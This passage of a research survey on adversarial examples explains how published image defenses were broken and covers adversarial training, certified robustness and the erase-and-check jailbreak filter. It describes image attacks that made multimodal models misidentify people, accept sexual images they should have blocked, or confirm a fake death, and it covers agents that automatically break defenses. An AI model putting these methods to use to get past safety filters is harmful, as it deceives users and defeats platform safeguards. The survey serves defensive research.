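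The defense's original evaluation did not include black-box attacks that query the defended network itself. Adversarial examples made on another network of the same design often fail on the defended one, because the two can differ a lot internally. Tramèr and colleagues first ran the gradient attack for 400 steps, and it found adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the network's output for tiny changes to a picture and saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. A gradient describes only the stretch where it is measured, so they averaged it over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the picture to find the overall slope. An attack of 100 steps using this average reduced accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16%, so the defense had made adversarial training less effective.

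**The Odds are Odd** is a detector based on the idea that random noise disturbs adversarial examples more than natural pictures. If the classifier's answer is y, the detector adds noise δ many times and measures how much y's lead over each other class i shrinks on average:

E[z_i(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ)] + [z_y(x) − z_i(x)]

Here z_i is the logit for class i. The detector rejects the picture if this sum is too large for any class. The part with noise is large when noise often changes the network's answer, and the part without noise is large when the network is unusually confident.

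Ordinary attacks set off the detector in one of these two ways. An attack that minimizes the change to the input stops just past the boundary between two classes, where noise easily changes the network's answer. An attack that makes the largest change allowed leaves the network abnormally confident. The designers' adaptive attack averaged over the noise, which made the answers more stable but left the confidence abnormal. They reported that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10.

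Tramèr and colleagues saw that an attacker needs a picture that looks normal on both counts. They picked a natural picture x_t from another class and searched for an altered picture x′ that minimized ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖², so that its logits resembled those of x_t. This alone reduced the detection rate to 17%, or 10% for a version of the detector that used ten kinds of noise. When they also averaged over the noise, the attack always fooled the classifier and the detector caught none of the pictures.

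**Asymmetrical Adversarial Training** looked strong enough that Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to survive. Its designers "seemed to have done everything right". The defense trains one detector for each class to give low scores to attacked pictures from other classes. One version picks the class whose detector scores highest and rejects the picture if that score is low.

The designers' adaptive attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes, but this doesn't always change the answer. If the right class scores 5 and a wrong one scores 3, adding 4 to both leaves the right class ahead. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a wrong class and tried to raise its score relative to the highest-scoring other class. They repeated this for each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result. With the rejection threshold set to reject 5% of natural pictures, accuracy fell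 from 55% to 37%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves by itself. Doubling the steps and adding restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more point, so the defense probably has some real robustness, though less than its designers claimed.

### Why no single attack would have been enough

The attacks that worked on these three defenses are not interchangeable. The Odds are Odd had already tested averaging over noise, which did not break its detector. Matching logits did break the detector, but Tramèr and colleagues expected that method to do poorly on adversarially trained networks. Taking more steps did not break k-Winners-Take-All. Four other cases add to the variety. All use CIFAR-10, but with different limits on how the attacker could change the images.

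| Defense | What it does | What the designers' test missed | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble diversity | Combines networks trained to differ in how they rank the wrong classes | The attacks stopped after too few steps | 48% → 0% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines many two-way classifiers | Unstable arithmetic at the output spoiled the gradient | 57% → under 5% |
| Mixup inference | Averages the answers for blends with other pictures | The attack averaged finished examples, not the gradient at each step | 57% → 44% |
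| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture | The attack did not average the gradient over the random deletions | 50% → 32% |

Ordinary care in running the attack was enough to break the ensemble diversity defense. Tripling the attack's step size reduced the network's accuracy to 26%, taking 250 steps instead of 10 reduced it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times reduced it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, fooled the network on the remaining images.

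None of this required new techniques, so Tramèr and colleagues blamed the designers' methods rather than their tools. Two common mistakes were copying an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defense and making the attack too complex. The designers of one detector combined four objectives in a single attack, which made it hard to see why the attack failed. Tramèr and colleagues instead made an ordinary adversarial example and searched along the straight line between it and the original picture for a point that passed both of the detector's checks. This reduced accuracy to zero with no detections.

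Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". They argued informally that for any given attack, somebody can build a defense that stops it and is still not robust. AutoAttack's designers had already tried their standardized set of four attacks on four of the thirteen defenses. On two of those four, AutoAttack succeeded only partly, while Tramèr and colleagues succeeded completely.

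The argument rules out a fixed attack that works on everything, but not a program that adapts. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, built one that searches over combinations of known techniques. It first tries removing layers or replacing their gradients to get a version of the network that is easier to attack. It then looks for a good attack and objective, and adds more attacks for the images that survived the earlier ones. It found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on 10 of 24 defenses, and did about as well or slightly better on the others. Yao and colleagues claimed to have automated only part of the work, because their program cannot invent techniques missing from its library. But Tramèr and colleagues had needed only known techniques for all thirteen defenses they studied, so this kind of search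 could probably have caught many of the designers' mistakes.

### Designers attacking their own work

Adaptive tests also go wrong because the person who runs them usually wants the attack to fail. Carlini and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman's warning that "you are the easiest person to fool". After spending months building a defense, its designers must then try as hard as they can to break it. They may have no paper if they succeed, but they can publish a failed attack as evidence of robustness, even if it failed because of a bug.

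Many designers are surely careful and do find flaws in their own work, but they mostly don't publish a defense after finding a fatal flaw in it, and this skews the published record. If twenty teams each have a worthless defense and test it with an attack that would expose the flaw nine times in ten, on average two teams will miss it, and those two are the most likely to submit papers. The literature can therefore be full of broken defenses even if each team tests fairly well.

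Careful testing also makes designers' published figures more accurate, though often not accurate enough. The designers of mixup inference measured 63% accuracy against an attacker who ignored the defense and about 57% against their own adaptive attack. Outsiders then reduced accuracy to 44%, so the designers' attack had accounted for about a third of the drop. Designers have also become more open, and those of all thirteen defenses in the 2020 study supplied their code. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) names adversarial training and certified defenses as the ones that have held up while others continue to be broken, though both have serious drawbacks.

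Outsiders have had little reason to test most defenses. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) observe in *AutoAdvExBench* that researchers do not usually count breaking one defense as a contribution, so published attack papers tend to break eight to thirteen at once. They report that later analysis had shown over thirty peer-reviewed defenses to be ineffective. Their own search found 211 distinct defenses with public code, so most of these have probably never faced a published attack by an outsider. This suggests that a milestone should specify who did the attacking. If people who had the code and wanted to break the defense could not get accuracy below 40%, that is much stronger evidence than its developers' statement that they tested it against an adaptive attack.

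### AI agents as outside attackers

*AutoAdvExBench* tests whether language models could do this checking. It contains 51 implementations of defenses from 46 papers, and 24 more from a self-study course whose writers made the code easy to analyze. An agent gets the code and 1,000 images, which it must alter within the usual limits. It succeeds if the defense's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

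In March 2025 the best agent on the real defenses, based on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke only 6 of the 51, but 18 of the 24 course exercises. Much of the difficulty was in handling researchers' code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defenses running in a usable form and computed gradients for 22. A single-step attack then worked on 13, and a many-step attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. The agents also lacked insight, and never found the fix when masked gradients misled the many-step attack.

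The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, July 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses and that all the agents together broke 37%. Those models are now well out of date, and current agents probably do better. *Claudini* (2026) reports that coding agents devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, mostly by recombining and tuning known methods. It proposes requiring every defense to survive at least automated attacks of this kind.

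This could change the incentives. In the March tests, an attempt to break one defense cost between $0.51 and $3.74, so a conference reviewer could order an attempt without needing a publication to justify the effort. A break is also easy to verify, because anyone can measure the defense's accuracy on the altered pictures. But a successful break may reflect a flaw in one implementation rather than in the idea behind the defense.

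An agent's failure to break a defense is much weaker evidence than a successful attack, especially if the agent could not get the code to run. Designers can also revise a defense until the same agents fail, which risks repeating the problem seen with the checklist for masking. So a reviewer would also need an attacker that the designers could not practice against.

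## Robustness to small bounded changes, and adversarial training

Most of the defenses described so far aimed for a classifier that still gives the right answer when an attacker changes each pixel by at most a fixed amount. This is the most studied goal in the field, and adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, has made the most lasting progress towards it.

### The norm ball

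The threat model allows any altered picture x + δ as long as the change δ is small by some measure of size, called a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single color value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and ℓ0 (not strictly a norm) is the number of pixels changed. All the pictures within a fixed distance of the original make up a norm ball. On CIFAR-10 the usual choice is

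‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255

Each of the picture's 3,072 color values, which run from 0 to 255, can go up or down by at most 8.

The ball is a stand-in for "looks the same to a person". If the correct label never changes inside it, a tester can count every wrong answer as a failure without human judgment. But the ball leaves out many pictures that also look the same. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the left is hardly visible, yet it can change many color values by much more than 8.

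### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a single optimization problem:

min over θ of E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y), taken over all δ in S ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, S is the set of permitted changes, and L is the network's error on a picture x with correct label y. E is the average over pictures. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the permitted change that does the most damage. The outer minimum is the developer's problem: find weights for which even this damage is small. Adversarial training approximates the inner maximum with a strong attack. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained as follows:

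1. Take a batch of training pictures and move each one to a random point in its ball.
2. Attack the current network with seven gradient steps, each of which changes every color value by 2.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the error on the attacked pictures, using the original labels.
4. Take the next batch and attack the updated network.

Danskin's theorem supports the third step. It implies that, for smooth functions, updating the network with the gradient at the worst-case picture reduces the worst-case error. Real networks are not smooth enough for the theorem to apply exactly, but the worst-case error did fall steadily during training.

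The one-pixel classifier from the discussion of gradient masking shows what adversarial training does. It labels a picture "cat" if the brightness is above 0.35 and "airplane" otherwise, so it correctly labels a picture of an airplane with a brightness of 0.32. An attacker who can add 0.05 raises the brightness to 0.37 and changes the label to "cat". Ordinary training would leave the boundary at 0.35 because the unaltered picture is already labeled correctly. Adversarial training moves the boundary above 0.37, but then a picture of a cat with a brightness of 0.36 gets the wrong label.

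Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had a similar loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures. It classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Under a 20-step attack, it still classified 45.8% correctly. Small networks trained adversarially gave the same answer for every picture.

The method only protects against other attacks if the inner search gets close to the worst case. To check this, Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The searches ended at many different altered pictures, but the error was nearly the same at all of them. The researchers conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would do much better. The experiment is good evidence but not a proof, because the searches could have missed a rare and much more damaging picture.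 Proofs for this threat model require other methods.

### Why the attacks must be fresh and strong

Adversarial examples depend on a network's weights, which change throughout training. If a developer computes the examples once and adds them to the training set, the network only has to learn those particular pictures, and an attacker can compute new ones against the finished network. Regenerating the examples for every batch keeps the network training on its current failures.

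Mądry and colleagues' results show that old attacks quickly become too easy to withstand. Their adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 86.0% of pictures made to fool an ordinary network. Its accuracy fell to 64.2% on pictures made to fool a separately trained robust copy, and to 50.0% when the same seven-step attack targeted the network itself.

Cascade adversarial training, which uses strong attacks precomputed on an earlier network, kept only about 15% accuracy at a limit of 0.015 in the ICLR 2018 study. Athalye and colleagues report that Mądry and colleagues' method kept over 70% at the same limit. The precomputed attacks may not explain the whole difference, because the cascade-trained network was otherwise trained only on one-step attacks.

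Training on fresh attacks also fails if the attacks are too weak. Developers have a strong reason to use one-step attacks, since each round of training with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as ordinary training. But a network can learn to resist one-step attacks without becoming robust, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), networks trained on one-step attacks with a limit of 12/255 classified 80.23% of unaltered pictures correctly but 0.00% under strong attack, so a developer who checked only ordinary accuracy would have missed the failure.

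This problem has shrunk but not gone away. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast training method that collapsed in half of its runs. With an added safeguard, it did not collapse in any of four runs and reached 50.45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small network. Multi-step training still did better, but took several times as much computation.

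### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Even after adversarial training became standard, papers were hard to compare because each team chose its own attacks and settings. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with the same settings for every model.

| Attack | How it searches |
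|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Follows the gradient of the usual training error and adjusts its own step size |
| Targeted APGD | Aims at each of nine wrong classes, using a ratio of differences between logits |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that produces each of nine wrong classes |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes to square patches, with up to 5,000 queries and no gradient |

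A picture counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The attacks compensate for one another's weaknesses. The second attack uses a ratio that stays the same when all the logits are multiplied by 100, as defensive distillation in effect did. Square Attack can find failures even when a defense masks its gradients.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and got lower accuracy than the original papers in almost every case. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, reports that the original figures were often more than ten percentage points too high. The choice of attack makes a large difference for some networks. In the 2025 study of catastrophic overfitting, one network had 51.31% accuracy under a 50-step gradient attack but 42.43% under AutoAttack. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that nearly all models without adversarial training fell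 below 10% accuracy under AutoAttack, which makes it too strong to be useful for comparing them.

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues turned this test into a public leaderboard, which covered more than 120 models by 2021. The leaderboard accepts only defenses that have generally non-zero gradients, make no random choices when classifying, and run no optimization loop. These rules roughly exclude the three kinds of obfuscated gradients, which makes the ranking more trustworthy. However, the ranking does not measure the robustness of the defenses it leaves out.

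The maintainers also knew that designers might adapt their defenses to AutoAttack, so they invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks and treat the lowest accuracy anyone has found as a model's best known result.

Later attacks have lowered the leading scores only slightly. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) applied a long series of attacks to top CIFAR-10 models. One model's robust accuracy fell from 71.10% to 71.00%, and another's from 67.75% to 67.57%. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) presented an attack that succeeded on more images than AutoAttack against every robust model tested, on both ImageNet and CIFAR-100 (a harder dataset with 100 categories). So AutoAttack's figures are still upper limits on true robust accuracy, though apparently close ones for models with strong adversarial training. Adversarial training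 has held up much better than most defenses in the previous two sections.

### The CIFAR-10 record since 2018

Researchers can track progress over many years because the images, the perturbation limit and the attack stay the same. The table shows some of the leading results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The first row uses gradient attacks by Mądry and colleagues and by Athalye and colleagues, and the other rows use AutoAttack. The clean accuracy for 2019 comes from an older copy of the leaderboard.

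| Year | What was new | Clean accuracy (unaltered pictures) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | Adversarial training with a seven-step attack | 87.3% | 46–47% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabeled pictures | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2023 | Tens of millions of synthetic pictures | 93.26% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | A modified network design | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic pictures and a better balance between network size and data | 93.68% | 73.71% |
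| 2024 | An added step that removes small variations inside the network | 93.63% | 75.28% |

Much of the gain came from more data and computing. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers used image generators to make more. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, needed over 10²¹ arithmetic operations to reach 73.71%. That is at least a fortieth of what it took to train the language model Llama 7B (about 4 × 10²² by a standard estimate), though the classifier only sorts small images into ten categories. Smaller efforts still get results close to those of 2018. For example, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), a mid-sized network with an add-on defense from 2025 reached 49.10% under AutoAttack.

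Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how far more computing could take the method. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic pictures, and fitted the error to a formula that, for perfect synthetic data, takes the form

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. Larger networks and more data reduce the first two terms, but not E. The fit predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. This estimate extrapolates far beyond any experiment, so it supports the claim that scaling alone is impractical more strongly than it supports a limit of exactly 90%.

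Part of the remaining error comes from the goal itself. AutoAttack fooled the 73.71% network on 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to label these altered pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of them as invalid because too few of the four could still recognize the original object. Some showed nothing clear, and others looked like a different object, so that most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%. The study was small, but it suggests that a limit of 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 pictures, and that perfect robust accuracy would require giving the original label to pictures that no longer show the original object.

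The latest gain, from 73.71% to 75.28%, is less certain than the earlier ones. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) added a step to the finished 73.71% network. Before each activation function, the step replaces any value close to its channel's average with that average. Within that range the slope is zero, as with a rounded pixel, and they acknowledge that the step masks gradients.

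They did test the step against a black-box attack and an adaptive one, but only on a much smaller network. On that network, the step raised accuracy under a 50-step attack from 51.56% to 55.50%, and their adaptive attack, which penalized changes that the step would block, lowered it only to 55.26%. Their description of the adaptive attack does not mention using a stand-in gradient on the backward pass, which is how Athalye and colleagues got past similar steps. Until outsiders try such an attack on the full network, 73.71% seems the safer figure to record.

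In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 entries with ordinary classifiers. The top entry was still the one from 2024. It classified 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, 18 points above its own robust accuracy and 5.9 points below the best ordinary model's 99.5%. Part of that 5.9-point gap is due to the ordinary model's better design and additional training data. When Bunzel compared each robust entry with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design, the robust entries were on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered pictures.

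### How robust models fare against other changes

A network that resists one kind of small change may not resist another, because the norm balls only partly overlap. If an attacker changes all 3,072 color values by 8/255, a standard ℓ∞ limit, the change has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, far outside the standard ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5. But an attacker limited to that ℓ2 ball can change a single color value by 0.5, or about 127 on the 255-point scale, which the ℓ∞ limit rules out.

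Some robustness carries over to a different kind of attack. Amini and colleagues trained a small network against ℓ∞ attacks. It classified 84.59% of unaltered pictures correctly and kept 59.98% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks of about 0.5. The 20 RobustBench models for that ℓ2 limit average 76.36%, though many of them are larger. Protection fades quickly against attacks larger than those used in training. The small network's accuracy was 49.12% at its training limit of 8/255, 28.12% at 12/255 and 11.97% at 16/255.

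Attacks that change a few pixels a lot do much more damage. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes an attack that can change only 50 pixels, around 0.1% of a typical ImageNet input, but by any amount. It cut the accuracy of two ImageNet classifiers built to be robust to just 7.4% and 7.8%. *Auto-ART* describes a broader test, MultiRobustBench, which ran nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths on 16 robust models. Against the worst of these attacks, the models did worse than random guessing. That result depends partly on how strong the strongest attacks were, but it suggests that training against one norm is unlikely to give general robustness.

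### Whether real attackers make small changes

Gilmer and colleagues went further in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), arguing that real attackers are seldom confined to tiny changes of any kind. The usual rules assume that the attacker is given a particular picture and must return one that looks almost identical. But somebody who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it down. Somebody uploading a banned picture can crop it, tint it or add a border, because viewers will still recognize what it shows. Other attackers can submit any picture they like, so they can look for one that the classifier already gets wrong.

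The usual reply, from Carlini and colleagues, is that resisting small changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. Rando and colleagues describe the norm ball the same way and also value it because it allows numerical comparisons.

This reply is right about a fully robust system, except for altered pictures whose meaning has changed, such as the invalid ones that Bartoldson and colleagues found. It is less convincing as advice for choosing a defense now, because no available defense stops every attack. The defender has to decide which attacks to make harder, and adversarial training makes some easier. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 0.5% of unaltered pictures, and the most robust one misclassifies 6.4%. An attacker who can submit any picture therefore has about thirteen times as many unaltered pictures that the robust model already gets wrong. The small-change goal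 is most useful when a person will look at the picture and the attacker needs that person to notice nothing.

### Image attacks on multimodal models

For years this kind of situation was hard to find outside the laboratory, but multimodal models have made it common. People ask these models questions about pictures to check facts or compare products. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes attacks that make a model perceive something different in a picture from what a person sees. A slightly altered photograph of a real event can lead the model to call the event fake. In another case, a model recommended whichever watch the attacker had chosen.

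The attackers need no access to the model itself. They work on public CLIP models, which convert a picture into a list of numbers representing its content. They use the same kind of multi-step gradient attack that Mądry and colleagues trained against to alter a picture until the CLIP models represent it much like a different picture they have chosen. The altered pictures also misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts to make models misidentify people or accept sexual images they should have blocked, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. These rates probably understate the danger, because a real attacker could test many versions of a picture in private before posting one.

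Earlier image attacks that tried to jailbreak models transferred unreliably between them. Attacks that make a model misidentify what an image shows transfer better, probably because different models process basic visual features in similar ways. These attacks also leave the model's refusal training intact. The model still answers honestly and within its rules, but its answer is based on a misidentified image, so training it to refuse more requests would not help.

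Even an attacker with full control over what the model perceives could not get a model with access to current news to say that a living billionaire had died today. But the attacker could post a picture of a headline about a billionaire's death, alter it so that the model perceives a photograph of a particular billionaire, and ask "who is it?" The model would name that person, and readers, who still see the headline, would take the answer as confirmation of the death.

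In these cases the attacker has to keep the change invisible, so robustness to small changes would be directly useful. It would also take a lot of compute. Adversarial training has taken over 10²¹ operations to reach about 74% on 32-by-32-pixel images, and Bartoldson and colleagues see the lack of a strong defense even for images this small as a sign that making large general-purpose models robust may be impractical.

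## Certified robustness and what its proofs cover

The accuracy figures for adversarial training are upper limits, because a stronger attack could still lower them. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no input within a stated set changes the model's answer. It gives a lower limit on accuracy, because no attack within the threat model can succeed on the pictures it covers, even one that nobody has invented yet.

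### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate for a classifier f at a picture x is a proof that

f(x + δ) = f(x), for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r

No later attack can overturn a correct certificate, because the proof covers every change within the radius r. If somebody finds a picture within that radius that gets a different label, the proof or the program that produced it must contain a mistake.

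Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly and for which it has a certificate at radius r. True robust accuracy may be higher, because a picture without a certificate may still be safe, but it cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy under the strongest known attack. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact methods, which always determine whether a harmful change exists, from conservative ones, which sometimes fail to certify a safe picture. At the time, exact methods worked only on networks with up to about 100,000 internal values, so larger networks needed conservative ones.

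Bound propagation starts with the range of values each pixel could take and computes, layer by layer, a conservative range that must contain every value the network could produce. The one-pixel classifier from the discussion of gradient masking computes the score 10x − 3.5 and answers "airplane" if the score is negative. If the pixel's brightness x is 0.32 and the attacker may change it by up to 0.02, x lies between 0.30 and 0.34 and the score between −0.5 and −0.1. Every possible score is negative, which proves that the answer stays "airplane". If the attacker may change the pixel by up to 0.05, the score could be anywhere from −0.8 to 0.2, so the method cannot certify the answer.

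In a deep network, the ranges become too wide. Suppose one layer copies the pixel x into two places and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always zero, but simple bound propagation treats the copies as two separate values between 0.27 and 0.37, so it computes a range of −0.1 to 0.1. Such errors build up over many layers until the final range allows several labels. Developers can train a network to keep its ranges narrow, but this restricts what the network can learn.

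### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing does not require any analysis of the network's layers. It turns an ordinary classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, whose answer is the label that f would give most often to noisy copies of the picture:

g(x) = the label c with the highest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise ε changes each color value by a separate random amount from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Others had proposed the method shortly before, but Cohen and colleagues proved a stronger guarantee for it. They certify a picture as follows:

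1. Make 100 noisy copies and find the label A that f gives most often.
2. Make another 100,000 noisy copies and count the votes for A.
3. Use the count to compute pA, a lower limit on the true probability of label A, and pB, an upper limit on the probability of any other label. The simplest choice is pB = 1 − pA.
4. If pA is above one half, compute the radius:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The theorem guarantees that g gives label A to every picture whose Euclidean distance from x is less than R.

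The proof works because the noisy copies of two nearby pictures overlap a great deal. Suppose an attacker moves the picture by δ. Cohen and colleagues considered every classifier that gives label A to at least a share pA of the noisy copies of x, and asked which of them would lose the most votes. With two labels, the worst one has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Even this classifier still gives label A to a share

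Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

of the noisy copies of the altered picture. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA), which equals R when pB = 1 − pA. The real network can't do worse than the worst possible classifier, so the proof needs no other facts about it. For the same reason, nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone, since the classifier with the flat boundary has the same shares and changes its answer just beyond R.

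As an example, let σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01. Then

R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

The guaranteed share of votes for A falls from 99% at the original picture to 91% at a distance of 0.5, 63% at a distance of 1, and 50% at 1.16. A change of length 1.16 spread evenly over the 3,072 color values of a CIFAR-10 picture alters each value by 1.16/√3072 ≈ 0.021, or about 5/255. The certificate therefore covers every change of up to 5/255 per value, but not every change within the usual limit of 8/255, because some of those have a length of 1.74.

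### Sampling error and cost

Because the vote is only a sample, a certificate from randomized smoothing has a small chance of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues capped this chance at 0.1% for each picture. In the example above, a tester would need about 99.1% of the 100,000 copies to get label A to claim a pA of 99% with 99.9% confidence.

Sampling also limits the certifiable radius. If all n copies get the same label, the lower limit on pA is still only 0.001^(1/n). With σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of about 0.75 for 100 copies and 1.9 for 100,000, even for a classifier that gives every possible picture the same label.

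Certifying one picture took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet with a graphics card of the time. Classification alone is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds on ImageNet with 100 noisy copies. But the system gives no answer when the vote is close, which happened for 12% of ordinary pictures with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by moving a picture to a point inside the certified radius where the vote is nearly tied. The certificate still holds for g there, but the system built on g often gives no answer.

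Noise also hides details that the classifier needs. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, with the best noise level for each radius.

| Euclidean radius | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified accuracy | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

These radii are small for pictures of this size. A standard ImageNet input has about 150,000 color values, so a change of length 1.0, spread evenly, alters each value by less than 1/255.

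### Certified and empirical accuracy

At the same radius, certified accuracy has been far below accuracy under attack. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) reports that the best of 17 networks trained with CROWN-IBP, a leading bound-propagation method from 2019, had a certified accuracy of 29% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The leading adversarially trained network of 2019 kept almost 60% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same radius. Some of the gap may be a real difference in robustness between the networks, and some may come from images that are safe but that the method cannot prove safe.

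Training a smoothed classifier on adversarial examples soon raised the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 from 0.47 to 0.60, though Ghiasi and colleagues measured the second figure on a smaller sample. Scale remained a problem, and *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) still describes exact verification of modern networks as difficult.

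### The Shadow Attack

A certificate shows that the label stays the same near a picture, but not that the label is right. In the one-pixel example, an attacker who can brighten the airplane from 0.32 to 0.45 gets the answer "cat". Bound propagation then correctly certifies this wrong label against any change of less than 0.1, because the boundary is at 0.35.

Ghiasi and colleagues built the Shadow Attack on this gap. It makes changes that are much larger than the certified radius but hard for a person to notice. To attack a smoothed classifier, it picks a wrong label w and searches for a change δ that minimizes

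L(x + δ, w) + λ₁C(δ) + λ₂TV(δ) + λ₃D(δ)

L is the classifier's error on the wrong label w, averaged over 400 noisy copies, so a low value means almost all copies are classified as w. The other terms keep the change inconspicuous. C penalizes a large overall change in any color, TV penalizes sharp differences between neighboring pixels, and D penalizes changing red, green and blue by different amounts. The resulting change looks like soft shading. In one case, it caused a photograph of a black swan to be classified as a "hook" with a large certified radius.

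On CIFAR-10, the attack worked on every picture for which the smoothed classifier gave an answer. At σ = 0.5, the attacked pictures had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for natural ones, so a user who trusted pictures with large radii would have trusted the attacked ones more. The result was weaker on ImageNet, where Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten wrong labels per picture. At the same noise level, the attacked ImageNet pictures had a smaller average radius than natural ones (0.38 against 0.61). Against CROWN-IBP networks at 8/255, about 33% of attacked pictures were certified with a wrong label, while only 28% to 29% of natural pictures were certified with the right one.

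None of this changes a classifier's certified accuracy, which testers compute from unaltered pictures with known labels. But a deployed system receives only the submitted picture and cannot check whether the original lies within the certified radius, so it should not treat a certificate as evidence that the picture is unaltered.

### Erase-and-check

Certificates for language models usually cover only attacks that add or change a limited number of characters or tokens (words and word fragments). *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) certifies a filter that screens requests before the model answers them. Its method, erase-and-check, was designed for attacks that attach gibberish to a harmful request. It erases the last token and runs the filter on what remains, then does the same with the last two tokens, and so on up to d tokens. If the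 filter flags the full prompt or any shortened version, the system treats the prompt as harmful.

Suppose d is 10 and an attacker adds six tokens to a harmful request. One of the shortened versions is then the original request. If the filter flags the original, the attack fails whatever the six tokens were. For a set of harmful requests P and any added string α of at most d tokens, this gives

share of prompts P + α that the system flags ≥ share of bare requests P that the filter flags

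The guarantee assumes only that the filter recognizes the bare request, so testers can compute it without running any attacks. A filter based on the language model Llama 2 flagged 92% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a common test set. A smaller classifier, trained on 400 of these requests, flagged all of the remaining 120.

Because an attacker gains nothing by making a harmless request look harmful, erase-and-check can reject a prompt when just one shortened version is flagged, whereas randomized smoothing needs a majority. Kumar and colleagues show that a majority vote over the same shortened versions could not certify more than d/2 added tokens. However, each extra version adds a chance of flagging a harmless prompt by mistake. With up to 20 tokens erased, the two filters still passed at least 97% of harmless prompts.

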